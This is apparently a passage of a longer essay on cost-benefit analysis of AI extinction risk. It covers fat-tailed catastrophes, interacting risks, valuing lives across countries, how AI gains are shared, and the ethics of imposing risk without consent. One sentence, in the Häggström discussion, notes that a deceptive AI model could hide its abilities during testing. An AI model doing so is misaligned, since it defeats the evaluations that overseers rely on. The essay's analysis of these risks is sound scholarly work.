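The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows this with a simpler version. Suppose the probability of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite if:

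k + 2 > γ

Expected utility is finite with γ = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with γ = 3.5 and k = 1. A fat tail therefore makes it infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Weitzman's version uses the expected value of an extra dollar, which is finite only under the stricter condition k + 1 > γ. Nordhaus's draft treats the first example as finite by this test too, but the example just fails, because 1.5 + 1 equals 2.5.

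Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000, whereas real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is extremely expensive. He also notes that the theorem does not include policies. If the worst asteroids were impossible to stop, their infinite expected damage would not affect what a society should do. He examined past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

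Nordhaus is right about the infinite loss, and Weitzman had already capped it. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The infinite loss matters even less for AI extinction, because Jones sets the utility of death at zero, which makes the loss finite. The loss could become infinite again if people survived in extreme poverty. On the γ = 2 curve, people with almost nothing are far worse off than the dead, so an analyst would need to cap that loss.

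Weitzman's practical warning still applies, and Nordhaus's reassurance from history doesn't help with AI, which has no comparable record. In an invented example, the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people is 10%, and the chance falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in the death toll, up to the whole world population. Disasters that kill more than a million people then have a yearly chance of only 1 in 10,000 but account for nearly 60% of expected deaths. A simulation with 1,000 one-year runs would usually contain none of them.

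Nordhaus suggests checking whether the result depends on which rare events the analysis leaves out. For example, a building code might plan only for earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance. The analyst can repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance from the fault approaches a fixed value, the cutoff does little harm, but if it keeps growing, the rarest events determine the answer and no cutoff is safe.

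### Several catastrophes at once

Testing each danger alone can also give the wrong answer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two dangers, each certain to halve consumption at the same later date unless averted. With γ = 2, people would permanently give up 40% of their consumption to avert either one. If averting each costs 35%, each policy passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society does best by averting only one danger.

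| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5.00 |
| Avert one | −4.62 |
| Avert both | −4.73 |

Once society has averted the first danger, people expect to be richer at the later date, so the consumption they would save by averting the second matters less to them. They would pay only 33% to avert the second danger, less than the 35% it would cost.

Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let w be the share of consumption people would give up to avert a danger and τ the share it costs. The benefit and cost in terms of utility are:

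B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

If society averts the first danger, the second is worth averting only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. In the example, B₂/K₂ is 1.24 and 1 + B₁ is 1.67, so the second is not worth averting. Many small programmes can have the same effect as a few large ones. If a society faces a long list of dangers, each worth 2% of consumption to avert and costing 1.5%, it should avert 17 of them with γ = 2 but only six with γ = 4. In another example, with three dangers, the best one to avert on its own is the one society should leave alone if it can avert the other two.

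Extinction risks interact differently, because removing one doesn't make survivors richer. But people who have paid to remove one are poorer, so removing a second may no longer be worth the cost. Suppose there are two independent extinction risks of 10%, and removing each costs 30% of consumption for life. On Jones's γ = 2 curve, people would pay up to 37.5% to remove the first. After paying 30%, they would give up only 28% of their remaining consumption to remove the second, so they should remove only one.

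Martin and Pindyck later extended their model from lost consumption to lost lives. They assume that the VSL is about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With γ = 2, a death is then as bad as an 88% fall in that person's consumption. A pandemic that kills 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption, and one that kills 10% is as bad as a 41% fall. They find that people would permanently give up more than 10% of consumption to be rid of major pandemics. The figure is that high partly because people face other threats too. The threat of economic collapse raises what people would pay to avoid pandemics, and vice versa.

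One defence of using a VSL here is that even a severe pandemic gives each person a small chance of dying. That argument doesn't cover a 10% risk of extinction. The interaction between programmes is negligible for a $100 billion rule, which costs a third of 1% of GDP, but it matters for budgets like Jones's 15.8%, which would leave much less for preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

### Why the average of the best answers is misleading

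The 8.1% of GDP that Stanford Graduate School of Business reported as "optimal spending" is the average of the best budgets in Jones's 10 million simulations. Each of those budgets is best only for someone who knows that the simulation's assumptions are true.

Suppose the extinction risk is either zero or 2%, with equal odds. In Jones's model, welfare is linear in the risk, so a planner who doesn't know which case is real should act on the average risk of 1%, for which the best budget is 15.8% of GDP. Averaging Jones's best budgets for the two cases, zero and 23.2%, gives only 11.6%. That figure is too low because the best budget rises less than proportionally with the risk.

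The right method is to calculate welfare in every simulated world for each candidate budget, average the results for each budget, and choose the budget with the highest average. With Jones's equation and ranges, this gives a budget of between 10% and 11% of GDP instead of 8.1%.

Averaging the best budgets from each simulated world can also overstate the best single budget. If the cost includes all ten years of safety spending, the best single budget across Jones's ranges is zero. The average is still above zero because a few of the simulated worlds have a high risk and very effective safety work.

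The 8.1% is what a society would spend on average if it could learn the true risk and the true effectiveness of spending before setting a budget.

### Choosing without probabilities

So far the analyst has had at least rough probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where people know what could happen but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI is harder still because nobody can list everything that could go wrong, and they think probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete. By contrast, doctors testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs.

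An analyst who maximises expected value uses a best guess for each probability, even when the probabilities are unreliable. An analyst who uses maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin seems to suit extinction risks, and it would work if one option were certainly safe, but no option for dealing with AI is certainly safe.

| Choice | Worst case |
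|---|---|
| Launch advanced AI now | The AI kills everyone |
| Wait ten years | A nuclear war or engineered pandemic that AI might have prevented kills everyone, or a less careful developer launches first |

The worst case is extinction whether we launch or wait, so maximin can't choose between them, even if the chance of extinction is 20% for one and 1 in 10,000 for the other. Maximin also gives perverse advice on the $100 billion safety rule. If the rule lowers the risk without removing it, the worst outcome is to pay for it and go extinct anyway. That is slightly worse than going extinct without having paid, so maximin, taken literally, would reject the rule.

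Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, would let regulators guard against the worst case when it is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities to it, and guarding against it doesn't require giving up a great deal. These conditions resemble those the philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

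The $100 billion rule arguably meets all of Sunstein's conditions, since it costs each American less than a dollar a day. A long ban on advanced AI is much harder to defend under them. If AI would halve the death rate, a one-year delay would cost around $40 trillion on Jones's assumptions, and people would still face the other catastrophes in the meantime. Someone who thinks that AI offers little, or that those other dangers are remote, could still support a ban under the same conditions. But calling those dangers remote is a judgment about probability, even without a number attached.

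Expected value is hard to avoid when both options are dangerous, but it doesn't always require precise inputs. A policy that passes a cost-benefit test at every probability an informed person could reasonably hold can be judged without a point estimate. If it passes at only some of them, the result depends on which estimate is right.

### When tiny probabilities swallow everything else

A common objection to expected value is that it leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, where a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Suppose extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives and an analyst counts each at $10 million. The $100 billion rule would then break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 100 billion. That reduction would save 10,000 lives in expectation, twice as many as airbags save in the United States each year. A government that reasoned this way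 could abandon road safety for any project with the slightest chance of preventing extinction.

The objection is much weaker against the 1 in 34,000 threshold, which is calculated by counting only Americans now alive. Airbags cut the average American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 68,000, half that threshold, and few people think that requiring them is fanatical. AI researchers also don't typically describe the risk itself as tiny; their median answers were 5% and 10%. But crash records show that airbags work, and there is no comparable evidence for AI rules.

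The problem comes from unlimited stakes. With a VSL that counts only living people, a 1-in-a-trillion cut in extinction risk is worth $3,400 to the entire United States, and nobody would give up airbags for that. Nordhaus's reply to Weitzman also limits the stakes, by treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. People who believe that every possible future life counts fully will find these limits arbitrary.

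Another reply is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the result then depends on how the analyst divides up the risk. A risk of 1 in 34,000 a year is above that threshold, but the same risk is 1 in 1.8 million a week, which is below it, so a government that assessed the risk one week at a time would never act.

A rule that might lower extinction risk by 1 in 100 billion might just as easily raise it by that much. The two possibilities won't cancel exactly, and with a quadrillion lives at stake, a slight imbalance would determine whether the rule is worthwhile, but nobody has evidence about which is more likely. Giving future people a limited weight avoids most of this problem. The modest weight Jones gives them triples what is at stake, which lowers the break-even threshold from 1 in 34,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

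## Finding who gains and who bears the risk

The $100 billion safety rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000, but that threshold is calculated for an average American. Two people who face the same risk can differ in how much they would pay to reduce it, how much of the wealth AI creates they would receive, and what they would lose if AI replaced them at work. A single total doesn't show these differences, because a policy that helps nearly everyone can have the same total as one that makes a few people rich and most people slightly poorer.

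### Deaths in rich and poor countries

According to the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, which covers 276 studies from 49 countries, a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by about 1%. A country half as rich as another therefore has a VSL about half as high.

Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 182 countries in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. They started with the $13.4 million that the US health department used for 2024, which is 156 times American income per head, and gave every other country the same multiple of its own income. Their figures are in international dollars, which adjust for price differences. Viscusi and Masterman (2017) had found lower values and a wider gap between countries in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*.

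| Countries | VSL in Pega and colleagues | VSL in Viscusi and Masterman |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | $360,000 | $107,000 |
| Lower-middle-income | $1.55 million | $420,000 |
| Upper-middle-income | $3.82 million | $1.2 million |
| High-income | $10.29 million | $6.4 million |

On the newer figures, an AI disaster that killed a million people would cost $10.3 trillion in high-income countries and $360 billion in low-income ones. A developer who wanted to test a risky system where failure would cost least would choose the poorest country that could run it. The gap between individual countries can be even wider. The method in the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $19.2 million for Luxembourg and about $240,000 for Tanzania, so a policy that saved one person in Luxembourg and killed 79 in Tanzania would count as a net benefit.

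The figures for poor countries are also the least reliable. Pega and colleagues count only 17 studies from low- and lower-middle-income countries. If the VSL falls faster than income among the poorest, as the few studies there suggest, the low-income value drops from $360,000 to about $60,000.

The main defence of income-based values is that people shouldn't have to buy more safety than they want. Pega and colleagues' figures imply that an average person in a low-income country, with about $2,300 a year, would pay $36 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. A government that used the American value would value the same cut at $1,343, and could make that person spend $500 on it, more than a fifth of their income. But if somebody else pays, a higher value gives poor people more protection. Sunstein concludes in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* that whether a uniform value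 helps poor people depends on whether the government subsidises safety or requires it.

Most people exposed to catastrophic AI risk live in countries that don't build the most advanced systems, and much of the cost of making those systems safer would fall on developers and taxpayers elsewhere. This weakens the case for placing a lower value on preventing their deaths. The OECD recommends income-based values by default, but accepts that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries, such as climate policy. AI safety policy also affects many countries.

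Whether deaths are valued at the world average or at each country's own value matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. A rule that averts 8,000 deaths a year spread evenly across the world is worth about $30 billion a year at the world average of $3.76 million per death, and about the same at national values. Using the American value for everyone would more than triple the total. The choice between the world average and national values matters when a disaster, or the protection against it, is concentrated in rich or poor countries.

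### Who would accept the risk

Jones models an average American but notes that people with different incomes would feel very differently about his gamble. In his simpler model, people should run the AI as long as v(c), the value of a year of life, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, where c is now each person's consumption as a multiple of the American average of $40,000.

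The average American refuses 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk. For someone who consumes half as much, v(c) is 2.5, so the risk is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, and the growth is worth it. People are indifferent when 7c − 1 = 10% / 2%, which means they consume 0.86 times the American average. The table shows the consumption below which people would want the AI to run.

| Growth that reaches the person | Yearly extinction risk | Limit with γ = 2 | Limit with log utility |
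|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.86 of the average ($34,000) | 0.37 ($15,000) |
| 10% | 1% | 1.57 ($63,000) | 55 ($2.2 million) |
| 2% | 1% | 0.43 ($17,000) | 0.02 ($730) |

At a 1% risk, the average American favours the AI if their own consumption grows by 10% a year and opposes it if the growth is 2%. Poor people would accept more risk than rich people for the same growth, but only if the growth reaches them. Only growth added by the AI counts, because consumption in this model stays constant when the AI is off. Someone whose income would rise by 2% a year with or without AI should accept no risk.

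The γ = 2 curve probably exaggerates how much rich and poor people disagree. On this curve, a 1% rise in the average American's income raises the value of a year of life by 2.2%, compared with 1.2% under log utility. The OECD's studies suggest a figure of about 1%, although its estimates for low- and middle-income countries run from 1.16% to 2.14%. If the figure were exactly 1%, v(c) would be 6 for everyone, rich or poor, and they would all reject 10% growth at a 2% risk. Jones is right that rich and poor people would disagree if the value of life rises faster than income, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

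The people who decide whether to take the risk may be unlike anyone in the table. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice for everyone, and they think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Competition could also push them to take the risk. On the γ = 2 curve, someone who consumes $4 million a year should refuse any yearly risk above about 0.014%, even for 10% growth. If Growiec and Prettner are right, the curve is a poor predictor of how such people behave.

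### Who receives the growth

Much of the 2026 research on sharing AI's gains consists of models and reviews, so it shows how the gains could be divided, not how they will be. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* (2026), AI complements the skills of some workers and can replace others. As AI improves, total output and the complementary workers' wages rise, while the replaceable workers' wages fall in absolute terms.

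Owners of capital may gain most. According to research reviewed in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), automation can increase wealth inequality by giving them a larger share of the gains. AI could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because poor countries have often developed by offering cheap labour and would lose that advantage if machines did the work for less.

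In Platypus Economics, Justin Wolfers also expects an unregulated market to give most of the gains to whoever owns the scarce inputs, perhaps a few people or a single monopolist. He says that a market equilibrium is not a moral judgement, and that how society should divide the gains is an ethical question on which an economist has one vote like everybody else.

How the gains are divided also changes how much extinction risk is worth taking, so it belongs in the cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, one consuming $80,000 a person and the other $20,000. AI would raise average consumption by $20,000 a person, or 40%, but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. The table uses the γ = 2 curve and leaves out any benefit from longer lives. The last column gives the risk at which the country's total expected utility is the same with and without AI.

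| Who receives the gain | Highest risk the richer group would accept | Highest risk the poorer group would accept | Highest risk for the country as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richer group gets everything | 2.5% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Everyone's consumption rises by 40% | 2.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Everyone gets $20,000 | 1.5% | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| The poorer group gets everything | 0% | 21.1% | 10.4% |

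An analyst who treated everyone as consuming the average of $50,000 would get a cutoff of 3.6% in all four cases. That is more than twice the correct cutoff if the richer group gets all the gains, and about a third of the correct cutoff if the poorer group does. In the last column, where everyone gains 40%, a 5% risk passes the test for the country as a whole, although half the population would be better off refusing it.

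### Why compensation fails

The hypothetical-compensation test works reasonably well for lost wages. If AI succeeds, the workers it replaces are still alive, output is higher, and a government can tax some of the gains to compensate the workers. After an extinction, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation.

Compensation for a risk of death therefore has to be settled before anyone knows the outcome. It could be a binding promise to raise everyone's consumption if AI succeeds. In the two-group example, people on $20,000 would need about $520 more a year for life to accept a one-time 1% risk of death, and people on $80,000 would need about $12,100. The compensation test doesn't require anyone to make such a promise.

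The richer group consumes four times as much as the poorer group but would need 23 times as much compensation. If a developer could choose which group to expose to the risk, the test would favour exposing the poorer one, because their consent would cost less.

### Weighting a dollar by who receives it

Distributional weights correct for this by counting a dollar for a poorer person as more than a dollar for a richer one. Suppose an early, safe use of AI would raise the richer group's consumption by $5,000 a person and lower the poorer group's by $2,000. This passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because the gain is larger than the loss. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $80,000, so the poorer group's loss counts as $32,000 and the project fails the test. With log utility, a dollar is worth four times as much, so the loss counts as $8,000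 and the project still fails.

Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, derives weights from a social welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes by how well off each person is. As he explains in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, a utilitarian function adds up everyone's wellbeing. A prioritarian function does the same after transforming each person's wellbeing so that a gain counts for more when the person is worse off. If it adds up square roots, for example, raising someone's wellbeing from 1 to 2 counts for more than raising it from 5 to 6.

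The choice of weights greatly changes the value of safety. On the γ = 2 curve, unweighted cost-benefit analysis values a year of life in the richer group at 21 times a year in the poorer group. Utilitarian weights cut the ratio to 1.3, and prioritarian weights based on square roots cut it to 1.14. Adler's book *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* argues that governments should use the prioritarian approach to judge rules on deadly risks, according to Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026). He objects to tying protection from death to what a person can afford.

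Prioritarian weights can lower the acceptable risk even though they give extra weight to gains for the poor, because extinction puts everyone at the bottom of the scale, where losses count most. If everyone gets $20,000 from AI, the highest acceptable risk falls from 8.7% with the utilitarian function to 4.6% with a square-root function. Bostrom expected prioritarian weights to favour an earlier launch, but the direction depends on how the analyst scores an early death. This calculation counts only the life people have left, and counting the years they have already lived could change the result.

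### Choosing the weights

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that no objective method can supply the weights. Economists often take them from people's attitudes to risk, as the calculations with γ = 2 do. But when someone chooses a certain sum over a coin flip, we learn only that she prefers it, not how much better off each extra dollar would make her. Adler assumes that people are neutral towards risk in their own wellbeing, so that their choices under risk do measure it. Hammitt regards this as an added assumption that we cannot infer from behaviour.

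Another method assumes that a small cut in the risk of death is worth the same to everyone. If poor people will pay a quarter as much for it as rich people, a dollar must matter four times as much to them. Hammitt points out that this amounts to measuring policies in units of survival instead of dollars, which again gives every life the same value.

An analyst who is unsure about the weights can find the value at which the conclusion changes, as with uncertain probabilities. The project that gives $5,000 to each richer person and takes $2,000 from each poorer one fails if a dollar is worth more than 2.5 times as much to a poorer person as to a richer one. Someone who puts that figure at 4 can agree with someone who puts it at 16 that the project should be rejected.

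### Leaving distribution to taxes

Many economists would rather approve the projects that produce the most and use taxes to distribute the gains. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget’s (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not*, criticises the 2023 American guidance, since revoked, for shifting policy analysis from efficiency towards redistribution. The example shows why relying on taxes is appealing. If the government took $2,500 from each richer person and a fifth of it disappeared in the process, it could still pay each poorer person the $2,000 they lost. Each richer person would still be $2,500 better off and no poorer person would be worse off, so rejecting the project would waste that gain.

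Large AI gains make redistribution easier. Chen finds that waste in transfers uses up most of their benefit when growth is modest, but that even inefficient transfers help a great deal when growth is enormous. If output rises tenfold, a 20% tax that wastes half its revenue still leaves as much to distribute as the whole economy produces today. If output rises by only 50%, the same tax leaves 15% of today's output.

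The effect of a capital tax on inequality also depends on how the government spends the revenue. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the tax reduces inequality in the short run if the government pays the revenue out as an equal basic income. It reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidises labour, and increases it if the revenue subsidises AI. A tax on the use of AI can reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because income from AI is more unequal.

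The objection is strong for lost wages within one country, provided the government actually makes the transfers. The analyst should therefore count the transfers that are likely, not all those that are possible. With the two groups, this choice determines whether the acceptable risk of extinction is 1.4% or 8.7%. Also, if AI destroys a poor country's export industries, its government can't tax the American owners who gained, and its people face the same risk of extinction as those owners.

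## Judging risk imposed without consent

Even if the developers of advanced AI shared its gains so fairly that every group in every country could expect to come out ahead, they would still have exposed about eight billion people to a chance of extinction, and almost none of them would have agreed to it. A cost-benefit total leaves out this lack of consent. Many philosophers and lawyers think it matters a great deal, but the simplest rule, which forbids imposing any risk on people without their consent, would also ban driving. Much of the argument is therefore about what rule to use instead.

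Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it begins to lift and asks his three passengers whether he should jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the passengers would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. One difference he points out is that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people whose lives he would be risking.

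The jump also fails a cost-benefit test. At a VSL of $10 million, a 1% risk of death costs each passenger $100,000, and nobody values five minutes that highly. To isolate consent, suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, jumping is the best option for the people in the car taken together, and the driver jumps without asking. The jump now passes the test, but the other two passengers could still complain that the driver gambled with their lives.

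### From job risks to imposed risks

The objection to using cost-benefit analysis for AI extinction risk has three steps.

1. Economists take most of their VSL estimates from labour markets, where workers accept danger for higher pay. Those workers could have turned the job down.
2. An AI that killed everyone would kill people who never worked for the company that built it or bought anything from it. They can't refuse the risk or move away from it.
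3. A favourable total therefore shows that the gains exceed the losses at prices taken from voluntary choices. It doesn't show that anyone may expose people who had no choice.

A regulator could use a higher VSL for involuntary risks, if the evidence supported one. That might correct the price put on those risks, but with any finite VSL, a large enough gain would still justify imposing them, and critics object to that too.

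In *At Risk with No Benefit*, the law professor Dov Waisman (2026) makes a similar case about pollution. He finds the VSL easier to defend for dangerous products, because consumers choose the product, benefit from it and tend to pay for making it safer. People who live downwind of a power plant may do none of these things.

### What is wrong with the exposure

Critics of imposed risk make several claims that are easy to confuse. One is that imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if no harm follows. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. Five times out of six, the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out, but most people think the shooter has still wronged the stranger.

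Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the act itself counts as a violation, and doubted that a theory of natural rights could draw that line in a principled way. Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" examines the morality of exposing others to risk. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that such exposure wrongs people by closing off options that used to be safe.

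If exposure to a risk itself wrongs people, a good outcome doesn't absolve those who imposed the risk. Häggström's example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The people who ordered the test didn't know, as physicists now do, that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

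Cost-benefit analysis can accommodate part of this claim, because people are willing to pay to avoid the exposure itself, before anyone knows who will die. Waisman thinks the VSL prices this exposure reasonably well, but argues that it doesn't capture a separate loss, the wellbeing that those who die would otherwise have had.

Another claim is that nobody may buy a person's right for the amount that person would pay to keep it. In *The Rights of Statistical People*, Lisa Heinzerling (2000) points out that if someone would pay $10 million to see a rival dead, and the official value of a life is lower, nobody concludes that he may shoot the rival. Yet economists commonly argue that a polluter may go on causing deaths if stopping would cost more than the value assigned to the lives lost. Courts put a price on a life in wrongful-death cases, but only after the death, when money is the only remedy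 left.

The usual reply is that the VSL applies to "statistical" lives. Heinzerling considers two meanings of the word. If a statistical life is the life of a real person whom nobody can yet name, not knowing the name is no reason to protect that person less. If it is only a sum of small risks, she argues, it makes no sense for analysts to discount future lives or count the years of life a rule saves, because those adjustments treat statistical lives as real lives.

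That reply is even weaker for extinction. It is uncertain whether an AI will kill everyone, but we know that if one did, the victims would be all the people alive at the time.

The remaining claim is that gains to some people don't justify endangering others. Waisman quotes the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who objects that in cost-benefit analysis a disadvantage to one person "can always be justified by a sufficiently large advantage to some other person". Waisman gives the example of families who live on fish from rivers that steam power plants pollute. Many of them may not buy the plants' electricity, work there or own shares. In 2015, the EPA estimated that a rule against the pollution would add $1.42 a year to the average household's electricity costs. According to Waisman, the EPA did not examine in any of its analyses whether the people at risk benefited from the plants or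 would pay for the rule.

AI differs from the power plants because it might bring longer lives and higher incomes to the people it endangers. This claim therefore has less force against AI than against a polluter, at least for people who would receive those benefits. Someone in a country that gains nothing from AI is in the same position as the fishing families.

### Why a strict rule fails

A strict right against imposed risk would forbid nearly everything. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airliners occasionally crash onto people on the ground. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

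Requiring everyone's agreement would also stop anyone from introducing a new technology, because each of eight billion people could veto it. Informed consent works in medicine because a patient who refuses stops only her own treatment. Hansson argues that any weaker arrangement doesn't count as informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical concept doesn't suit projects on this scale.

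The blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who believe in strict moral duties would find it hard to oppose advanced AI "without hypocrisy", since building it only raises the possibility that people may die, as driving does.

His charge works against someone who thinks all imposed risk is wrong, but not against someone who thinks the size of the risk matters. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that an average American has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the roads each year. A one-time 10% risk of extinction is as large as a thousand years of that road risk, so a person can accept road traffic and refuse the AI without contradicting herself.

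### Rules that permit some risks

Hansson's own solution is a fair exchange of risks, in which people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving fits this rule fairly well, because pedestrians also ride in cars and eat food that lorries deliver. Waisman thinks the best justification for pollution risks is similar.

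AI risk is mostly one-sided. A few companies can endanger a farmer in Tanzania, who can't endanger them in any comparable way. The farmer might still come out ahead if AI produced medicines that reached Tanzania, but nobody has to send them. A company could come closer to meeting Hansson's condition if it had an enforceable duty to share the gains.

A threshold permits any risk below a certain size. Häggström would not object to a new model with a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, but he is unsure about one in a million. With eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as American driving causes in three months. He takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk, 5% and 10%, are at least 50,000 times higher than one in a million.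 A threshold that permits everyday risks would not permit these, so a developer who relies on such a threshold has to show that the researchers are badly wrong.

Häggström doubts that developers can show this by testing their models, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model capable of deception could hide its abilities during testing. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which cites Oberdiek, deals with a smaller problem, AI agents that take risks on behalf of their users. It argues that developers must test such systems extensively to avoid negligence, but gives no general rule for when the remaining risk becomes reckless.

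Nozick considered letting people cross others' boundaries if they paid full compensation. Compensation for extinction would have to be paid in advance, and on Jones's γ = 2 curve no payment is enough for a risk above 1 in 7. Paying in advance wouldn't remove the objection about consent either, just as leaving a car's market price on the owner's doorstep doesn't give you permission to take the car.

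Democratic authorisation lets a political community accept a risk on its members' behalf. For this, Häggström would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and he sees neither at present. In his criticism of Bostrom, he suggests consent from a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. An American election can't provide that consent, because Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) uses the term "domination" to analyse cases where people suffer from someone else's decision about an AI system without having a say in it.

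A majority also can't simply waive a minority's rights. Democracies impose risks that some citizens voted against, for instance by licensing nuclear power stations, but usually within legal limits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts its legal analysis of existential risk from AI with the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and several regional treaties protect. If governments owe that protection to each person, they would still owe it to people who were outvoted.

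Ex ante contractualism permits a risk only if people in each position could reasonably accept it beforehand, given their own chances of gaining and losing. In the country split between people on $80,000 a year and people on $20,000, the limit is the lower of the two groups' limits. If AI raises everyone's consumption by 40%, the highest acceptable risk is 2.2%, compared with 5.8% when judged by total welfare. Giving everyone an extra $20,000 instead raises the total-welfare limit but lowers the contractualist limit to 1.5%, because the richer half gains less than it would from a 40% rise. If one half gets all the gains, no risk is acceptable, because the other half would bear the risk and gain nothing.

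Contractualists don't usually treat every refusal as a veto. They compare the complaints on each side, so the richer half might have to accept a risk somewhat above 2.2% if refusing would keep the others poor. Longer lives would also raise these limits. Jones's average American would accept a risk of up to 29% if AI halved the death rate, so this rule is the most promising one for a defender of AI development.

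But a healthy young person could also object to a launch this year if another year of safety work would reduce the risk, while a dying person could object to the delay. Which objection is stronger depends largely on how much that year of work would reduce the risk.

### Russian roulette and surgery

Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the same comparison. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, close to the 18.3% mean estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment in the latest AI Impacts survey.

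In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom names these writers and replies that risky surgery is a better comparison. His patient has advanced heart disease and can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily chance of a fatal attack. A bypass operation might kill him at once, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. The patient may want to wait if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

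The surgery analogy reflects that people who decline AI will still die of something else, whereas the roulette analogy implies that declining removes the danger altogether.

But surgery requires the patient's consent, and in Bostrom's example the patient makes the decision. With AI, whoever builds it decides for eight billion people, many of whom are healthy. Doctors operate without consent in emergencies, when the patient can't answer and waiting could be fatal. People can answer questions about AI, and about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, so waiting a year is much less dangerous for most people than for a patient with months to live.

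The analogy fits someone with terminal cancer much better, and she might well agree to the operation. But she can't take the risk alone, because if the superintelligence kills her, it also kills the people who refused.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that his simple model would also justify mass killing. The model favours launching superintelligence at any extinction risk below 97%. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. His model therefore also favours killing 97% of people for certain, nearly eight billion, so that the other 3%, about 250 million, can live for 1,400 years.

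The reader thought that almost everyone would find that deal abhorrent and that the gamble is worse. Survivors of the mass killing could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the killing to the gamble, but reject both.

Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out a great deal, which is why he went on to build others. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the two have the same consequences by some measure. A lottery for survival would also produce extremely unequal outcomes, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

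The reader replied that high risks are still acceptable under the more complicated models. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

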